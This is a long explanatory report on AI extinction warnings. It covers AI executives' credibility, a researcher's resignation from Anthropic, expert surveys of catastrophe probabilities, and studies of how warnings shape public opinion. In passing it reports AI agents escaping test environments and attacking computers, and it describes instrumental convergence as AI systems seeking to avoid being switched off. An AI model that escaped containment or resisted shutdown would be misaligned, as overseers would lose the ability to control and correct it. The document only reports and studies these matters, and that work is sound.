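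Some warnings are weak evidence of sincerity because the law requires them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before they sell shares to the public. A company that privately dismissed the risk of extinction might still mention it in a prospectus on its lawyers' advice.

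### Advice that the speaker does not follow

Climate researchers who fly to conferences face a complaint much like the one against AI companies. Attari, Krantz and Weber tested its effect in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016). In two large online surveys, people read about a researcher who gave advice on saving energy, and the details of the researcher's own energy use varied. A large carbon footprint sharply reduced the researcher's credibility and made readers less willing to cut their own energy use.

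In a second set of experiments, published in 2019, the same team found that a communicator's large carbon footprint reduced support for the public policies they recommended, as well as for changes at home. But communicators regained most of their lost credibility if they had since cut their own energy use.

These results probably apply to AI executives' calls for regulation, because the climate experiments measured support for policy. They don't show that an executive's conduct makes people doubt the danger itself. Someone can ignore a frequent flyer's advice about flying and still think the planet is warming. The charge against AI executives is also more serious in one respect, since one researcher's flights add almost nothing to climate change, while a frontier company creates a good part of the danger it describes. An executive also has no easy equivalent of insulating the house, because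 the obvious way to reform would be to stop building frontier models.

People may judge a speaker less harshly for admitting to the conduct they condemn. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of a wrong falsely signals that they don't commit it themselves. The five studies used short stories about everyday misconduct, such as downloading music illegally. Readers found condemnation more convincing as a sign of good behaviour than a direct claim to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about their conduct.

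The fourth study introduced "honest" hypocrites, who condemned something and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Readers did not hold the inconsistency against them, and judged them about the same as people who did it without condemning it. In the fifth study, hypocrites who confessed to an unrelated wrong got no such benefit.

Anthropic comes close to being an honest hypocrite. It says openly that it is building a technology it considers among the most dangerous in history, so nobody who has followed the company can feel deceived about that. When Amodei conceded in August that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", he admitted a different failing, and the fifth study suggests that this kind of admission won't help against a charge of hypocrisy.

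But admitting that you build AI removes only one possible false signal. A company that constantly talks about danger also implies that it takes unusual care, and if it doesn't, its warnings mislead people in the way Jordan and colleagues describe. Their experiments also used stories about small wrongs. A driver who admits to speeding is more honest than one who denies it, but is just as dangerous to pedestrians.

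A third group of researchers, Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009), asked people about organisations involved in capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, in *How organizational motives and communications affect public trust in organizations*. People assumed that industrial companies were serving themselves and that environmental groups were serving the public. They thought a company was less honest, and trusted it less, when it gave environmental reasons for supporting carbon storage than when it gave economic ones.

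This is compatible with the experiment with Joe the Shoulder, a criminal who gained trust by unexpectedly taking a position that could hurt him. The companies risked nothing by describing their own motives, and the description flattered them. Audiences seem to give speakers credit for taking a position against their own interests, but not for claiming to mean well.

The carbon storage study is the closest of the three to the position of AI companies, because it concerned businesses promoting a new technology that few people understood. It suggests that Anthropic may lose trust when it says it builds AI because someone careful should be at the frontier, even if that is its real reason. An executive who added that the company also expects to make a lot of money might come across better. But the carbon companies were not warning anyone about their product, and Terwel and colleagues measured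 trust in the organisations, not belief in a danger. None of these experiments involved an AI company, and volunteers reading a page about a stranger may react differently from people who have heard about the same few executives for years.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry, as critics say a sincere believer should. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that they were gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. He said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was "a marketing stunt". According to a transcript of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*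 (2026), he also said that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private.

Critics usually suspect executives of exaggerating the danger in public, whereas Coxon accused them of understating it. Either would be a reporting bias, but readers would need to correct for exaggeration by lowering their estimate of the danger and for understatement by raising it.

Coxon's case against OpenAI and Anthropic was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to be first. In an interview for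 Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Reports differ on how long Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) implied three years at Anthropic, but that figure covered both employers. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which means he arrived around May. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a report that he started in July, which would allow ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Four months is the best-supported figure because Coxon gave it himself and linked it to the date his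 shares would have vested, which Anthropic could easily have contradicted.

Most of his first-hand knowledge was therefore about OpenAI. He also worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, rather than on safety. His account of what colleagues believed is probably more reliable than his judgement of whether they were right.

Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the posts two days after they appeared, and paddo counted 169 million on 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million views in two days. X counts repeat views by the same person, so fewer people saw the posts than these figures suggest.

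Coxon attributed the attention to timing, because AI agents had recently broken out of several test environments. Lichtenberg also attributes it to growing anger about data centres and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike or Sharma.

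The replies from colleagues are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%, though within ten years rather than by the end of the decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. A third, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

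These employees defied one expectation from the river experiment and confirmed the other. People expect staff to defend their employer, especially one about to sell shares, so Hubinger's admission is hard to explain as a reporting bias. It is a poor advertisement for a company that sells itself on safety, though it could conceivably advertise how powerful Anthropic's models will be. A knowledge bias is much easier to suspect. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, told PBS that many people with these fears happen to work at Anthropic. Marks's observation about senior staff could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or only that the company's founders, who started it because they were worried, still hold the top jobs.

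Amodei replied on 13 September, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei had ruled out halting training in his essay of 12 September. Paddo concludes that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, because a chief executive could have questioned what a four-month employee knew. But Amodei had already published much the same warning, so the public learned little new about him from his agreement with Coxon.

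Sceptics concentrated on the publicity. Gizmodo described a "media tour" and remarked that Coxon would have more career choices than a week earlier. Others noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time. A sincere person who wanted to be heard would plan the announcement as carefully as an attention-seeker would, so the planning is not evidence for either. Forlini complained instead that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do, which may be a fair criticism of the message but has no bearing on whether he meant it.

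### Resignation as a costly signal

Coxon's departure persuaded some people whom executives' warnings had not, because he gave up shares by leaving. Economists and biologists call such an act a costly signal: it shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Employees at Anthropic have to stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. The company was reportedly aiming for a stock-market valuation close to $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited until November, kept the shares and still had a story to tell.

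How strongly an act signals sincerity depends on how much more likely a sincere person is to do it than an insincere one. If a sincere person is ten times as likely to resign in protest, an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is sincere should raise that to about 91% after the person resigns. An observer who starts at 10% reaches only 53%, so a committed sceptic can accept that resigning was a sacrifice and still be undecided.

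| How likely a sincere person is to resign in protest, compared with an insincere one | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely | 53% | 91% |
| Three times as likely | 25% | 75% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 50% |

Nobody has measured the true ratio, and other possible motives lower it. A person might resign for fame, out of resentment, or to start a career as a critic. Coxon said he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing body. However, an observer should weigh the rewards he could have expected before resigning, not those he got. Sharma's resignation seven months earlier had drawn a small fraction of the attention that Coxon's did, and Coxon had no good reason to expect a hundred times as much.

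A more awkward possibility is that he was going to leave anyway. Someone who dislikes a job and adds a warning to the resignation loses only some friendships and the chance of being hired in the industry again. In that case, the lost shares would show only that he wanted to go, and only the smaller losses from speaking out would be evidence that he believed the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is a clearer case, because he risked his equity by keeping the right to criticise the company, not by leaving it.

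Coxon also hasn't cut every financial tie. Ramkumar told PBS that he no longer had "skin in the game", but Axios reported that he still owned shares in OpenAI. How those shares affect Coxon's credibility depends on the earlier question of whether talk of extinction hurts or helps AI companies. If it hurts them, he was speaking against his own financial interest, which makes him more credible. If it makes their technology sound valuable, he stood to gain. But he mostly said that OpenAI behaved irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote its shares.

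Giving up the same sum of money is also a weaker signal from a rich person than from a poor one. Axios observed that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. They gave up future income but kept a fortune, or at least enough to live on comfortably. Kokotajlo's equity was about 85% of his family's wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly in October, or nearly $29 billion each, according to a headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei*. A founder who gave up half of that would have made one of the largest financial sacrifices in history and would still have about $14 billion. For people that rich, giving up control of the company might be more convincing than giving up money.

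Greed is also a less complete explanation of why founders carry on once they are rich. Another billion would hardly change their lives, so those who continue are more likely to do so for power or status, or because they believe their own account of why they should be the ones to build AI.

An employee's decision to stay is much weaker evidence about their sincerity than a decision to resign. Suppose half of employees are sincere, and 1% of the sincere ones resign in protest, compared with 0.1% of the insincere ones. The probability that an employee who stays is sincere falls only from 50% to 49.8%, because 99% of the sincere ones stay too. The fact that thousands of people stayed when Coxon resigned is therefore poor evidence that he was alone in his fears.

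## How far the experts agree

Several of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him about the danger, but they worked at a company founded by people who feared AI. Elsewhere in the field, individual estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from below 1% to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) attributes the low figure to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the high one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. With a range this wide, people can find an expert to support almost any view. Surveys give a better idea of how many experts hold each view, although the results depend heavily on whom the surveyors count as an expert and what they ask.

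### Who counts as an expert

Someone who has spent ten years improving image recognition may never have thought about whether advanced AI could escape human control. A safety specialist has thought about it a great deal, but probably chose the job because they were already worried. Professional forecasters may know little about AI but have a good record of predicting events.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the median, or middle, answer from each group. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, gave 0.38%. AI specialists gave 3%, and people who study existential risks in general gave 4.75%, more than twelve times the superforecasters'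 figure. That last group had only 15 people, so its estimate is very uncertain.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through the arguments together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers picked people from opposite sides, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical members of each profession.

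The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives little reason to trust one of these groups' predictions over the other's. It found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on questions about the next three years, it might have no advantage on questions about 2100.

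### The 5% estimate

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. In October 2023, the group surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each answered one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer to the most general question was 5%. A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

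Answers to differently worded questions were inconsistent. People asked only about catastrophes caused by humans losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, but losing control is one of several ways in which AI might end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably came from the wording rather than from differences between the groups. The 5% figure is therefore best read as "unlikely, but far from negligible". Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

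Sixty-eight percent of these researchers thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Some of the researchers the survey was meant to represent objected to it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries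 to do as much good as possible and has campaigned on AI's dangers.

Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to a question about AI's overall effect on humanity, but not to the three questions about extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% with the assumption and 5% or 10% without it, so the assumption can't have produced the result. Dietterich also said that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, which is harder to answer. Grace largely accepts this, but replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had often claimed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. The 5% is good evidence of what researchers believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence of the size of the risk.

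Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried people might have been more likely to respond. However, the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. About two years later, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median was around 50%. Most of them presumably came because they were already interested in the subject. If worried people had dominated the AI Impacts survey, its median would probably have been closer to the Harvard audience's.

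The choice of respondents made a similar difference in a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Its respondents resembled junior professionals in the AI safety community, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Only 38% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

### What worries researchers most

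A larger survey from University College London seems to contradict AI Impacts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and sorted them into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of replies, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Hype accounted for 5.1% and existential risk for 3.4%. They conclude that a few powerful voices have made existential risk far more prominent in public debate than it is among researchers.

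That is a fair conclusion about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose every AI researcher is certain that AI will spread misinformation and also sees a 5% chance that it will cause extinction. They could all reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is already happening. The London researchers would then correctly find that nobody worried most about extinction, and AI Impacts would correctly find a median estimate of 5%. Similarly, a quarter of American voters called extinction likely without ranking AI among their top issues.

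Asking respondents for only their greatest worry can hide how many are concerned about other dangers. Only 8.8% of the London respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry, but when AI Impacts asked researchers to rate eleven dangers separately, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 3.4% also leaves out closely related fears. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. One respondent in that category worried about using AI for increasingly high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shared human interests. There were further categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower, because one reply could count under as many as three headings. Few researchers named any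 such fear first.

AI Impacts has criticised the London survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 99,516 people were invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the analysis used 4,260 (4.3%). The 7.6% figure is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' response rate of 15%, which also includes people who did not finish. More than nine in ten of those invited to the London survey did not take part, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

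### Safety specialists and their colleagues

Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, tried to find out why they disagree. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
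| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed widely from the other two groups on the first three statements, but all three groups tended to agree with the last. Overall, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

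Field suspects that many of the doubters don't know the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Among people unfamiliar with research on supervising very capable AI, 41% thought they could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 15% of those who knew the research well.

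But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, so the averages for that group are rough.

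The industry column may seem inconsistent with the warnings from company leaders. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But "industry" in these surveys covers anyone who works on AI at any sort of company, and neither survey reports separate results for frontier companies. Outsiders know about opinion inside those companies mostly from employees who chose to speak publicly, such as Coxon and Hubinger, and they may be more worried than colleagues who stay silent.

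### Newer surveys

Both large surveys took place before AI agents had attacked anyone's computers. The results of more recent surveys sound more alarming, partly because the questions were about smaller disasters.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, from 37 countries according to MIT Sloan (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They thought affordable precautions would cut that to about 12%.

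Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so the one in five chance that experts gave of a catastrophe by 2030 includes events far less severe than extinction. American regulators typically value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, a million deaths would be at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. The attack by a swarm of agents that Amodei feared in September 2026 would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

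The experts also disagreed about which dangers mattered most. Each picked three of the 24, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was much lower for a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

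| Group | Date of survey | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no time limit | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
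| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Some disagreements about the danger may be about how fast AI will improve. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, whereas in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts could agree on the risk in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates, because they disagree about which scenario is more likely.

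Experts have recently tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. One benchmark can't show which scenario is coming, but this result is a reason to give the 10% figure more weight than the experts might have given it that spring.

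### More hopeful than the public, and more afraid

Experts are generally more optimistic about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. More than a third of that public sample, but fewer than 1% of researchers, thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives. The comparison is approximate because the researchers came from all over the world, although the British researchers gave similar answers to the rest.

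Pew Research Center found an even wider gap in the United States when it surveyed the public and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. But the two groups largely agreed about regulation, with more than half of each more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

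The more optimistic group can also give the gravest warnings because people judge AI's overall effect mostly by what they expect to happen, but can warn of extinction even if they think it improbable. Suppose a researcher sees a 75% chance that AI will make life much better, a 20% chance that it will change little and a 5% chance that it will end humanity. A neighbour sees a 90% chance that AI will make life somewhat worse, through lost jobs and fake videos, a 9% chance that it will help and a 1% chance that it will end humanity. The neighbour is much gloomier about AI overall, but the researcher thinks extinction is five times as likely.

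The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts and the public in 2026. In the April–May survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. A few weeks later, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harmful event by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. These results show that people can expect less good from AI than experts do and also less chance of disaster. They don't directly show that the public doubts warnings of extinction, because a major harmful event could be far smaller than that.

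The most likely reason is that experts expect AI to be more powerful than the public does. The institute asked people to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts averaged 8.06 and the public 7.25. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as credit cards can worry about fraud and lost jobs, but has little reason to expect it to cure cancer or end the world.

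Many experts also have both high hopes and serious fears about AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists published in 2025, Luye Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues, who cite the survey, put the figure for the public at 21.2%. An ambivalent scientist who talks about curing disease in one interview and catastrophe in another may seem to contradict themselves, even though they are sincere in both.

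Many researchers think the public's fears about AI are misplaced. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. The public may therefore hear from one expert that AI could kill everyone and from another that this fear comes from misunderstanding.

### When experts disagree in public

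Scientists usually lose more trust by disagreeing openly than by admitting uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on how people respond to uncertainty in science. Reports that scientists disagreed tended to make people less trusting or less convinced, while technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually did no harm and sometimes helped. If the same is true of AI, one researcher who puts the risk at "somewhere between 1% and 20%" should lose less trust than two who argue on television, one for 1% and the other for 20%, even though the audience learns much the same in both cases.

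The damage also depends on how people explain the dispute. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) found that some people attribute disagreements between experts to bias or incompetence, while others think the world is complicated and the question is hard. Bias is an easy explanation for disputes about AI. People who distrust the companies can blame their financial interests, and people who distrust the worried researchers can blame effective altruism, as some critics of the AI Impacts survey did.

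News coverage can make experts seem more divided than they are. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many economists had taken each side on various policy questions. Participants who also read a comment from an economist on each side were less able to tell the questions on which economists largely agreed from those that divided them. A broadcaster who invites LeCun to debate Yampolskiy leaves out the many researchers whose estimates of the risk lie between 1% and 99%.

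Climate scientists have an easier message to communicate. Cook and colleagues (2013) examined the summaries of almost 12,000 papers and found that, among those taking a position, 97% agreed that humans were causing global warming. This was a yes-or-no question about something already happening and measurable. But when Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries about the consensus, participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement much more than they changed their own beliefs, and their support for public action did not increase.

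AI researchers have no equivalent of the 97% agreement among climate scientists, because they disagree about how likely an unprecedented event is, and much of the technology that might cause it does not exist yet. Both sceptics and campaigners can also use their median estimate. A sceptic can say that the typical AI researcher thinks humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding the worst, and a campaigner can reply that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing. Climate scientists also give ranges when asked about the future, such as how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, but nearly all of them agree on the basic fact that humans are warming the planet.

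AI researchers come closest to consensus on what to do. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. People can agree with that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. The 2023 statement on extinction gave no probability, so people with different estimates could sign it too. But the list of signatures doesn't show how many researchers saw the statement and chose not to sign.

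## What warnings do to people who hear them

A public discussion of AI's dangers can make people more worried about AI, at least if they chose to attend. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that chatbots might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Before and after the event, audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people they could match across both surveys.

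The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median could not have risen by less than 20 points. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 respondents (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

Newcomers to the subject moved most, and people who called themselves experts did not move up at all.

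| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. The most likely explanation is that people learn most from arguments they haven't heard before. But the experts whose estimates fell were only two people, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone the talk had just persuaded might have decided they had known very little beforehand.

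People who choose to hear such a talk may also be unusually open to its argument, so their reaction doesn't show how the general public would respond. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. Forty of them answered only the first survey, and some of those may have left unimpressed.

Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered both surveys without hearing the talk, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they could guess which answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, when the effect might have worn off.

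### Early tests of articles and videos

Three years before the Harvard event, Alexia Georgiadis used much the same method for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of such dangers. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch participants, who answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The increase was about the same as at Harvard, but from a much lower starting point. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

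Georgiadis also asked participants to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. After seeing the article or video, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This result probably overstates the change in belief, because people who have just seen a news report about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what might do so. There was again no control group.

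### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics who suspect companies of using warnings of extinction to distract people from AI's present harms assume that the distraction works. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this assumption between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

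The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on opinions about present harms was inconsistent.

| What people rated about present harms | Scale | Effect in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
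| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 effect supports the critics, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the likelihood that some would look significant by chance. After the adjustment, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The only effect in the table that passed was the +0.18: reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms.

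This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. The critics could still be right about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also much less exposure than several years of news coverage.

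### Why extinction might be a poor rallying cry

Making people more worried is easier than getting them to do something about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is the wrong subject for anyone who wants the public to demand regulation. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people over AI. They offer three psychological reasons:

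- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make them defend the beliefs they already hold and dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage better with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

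The team then tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was one of the two weakest themes for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

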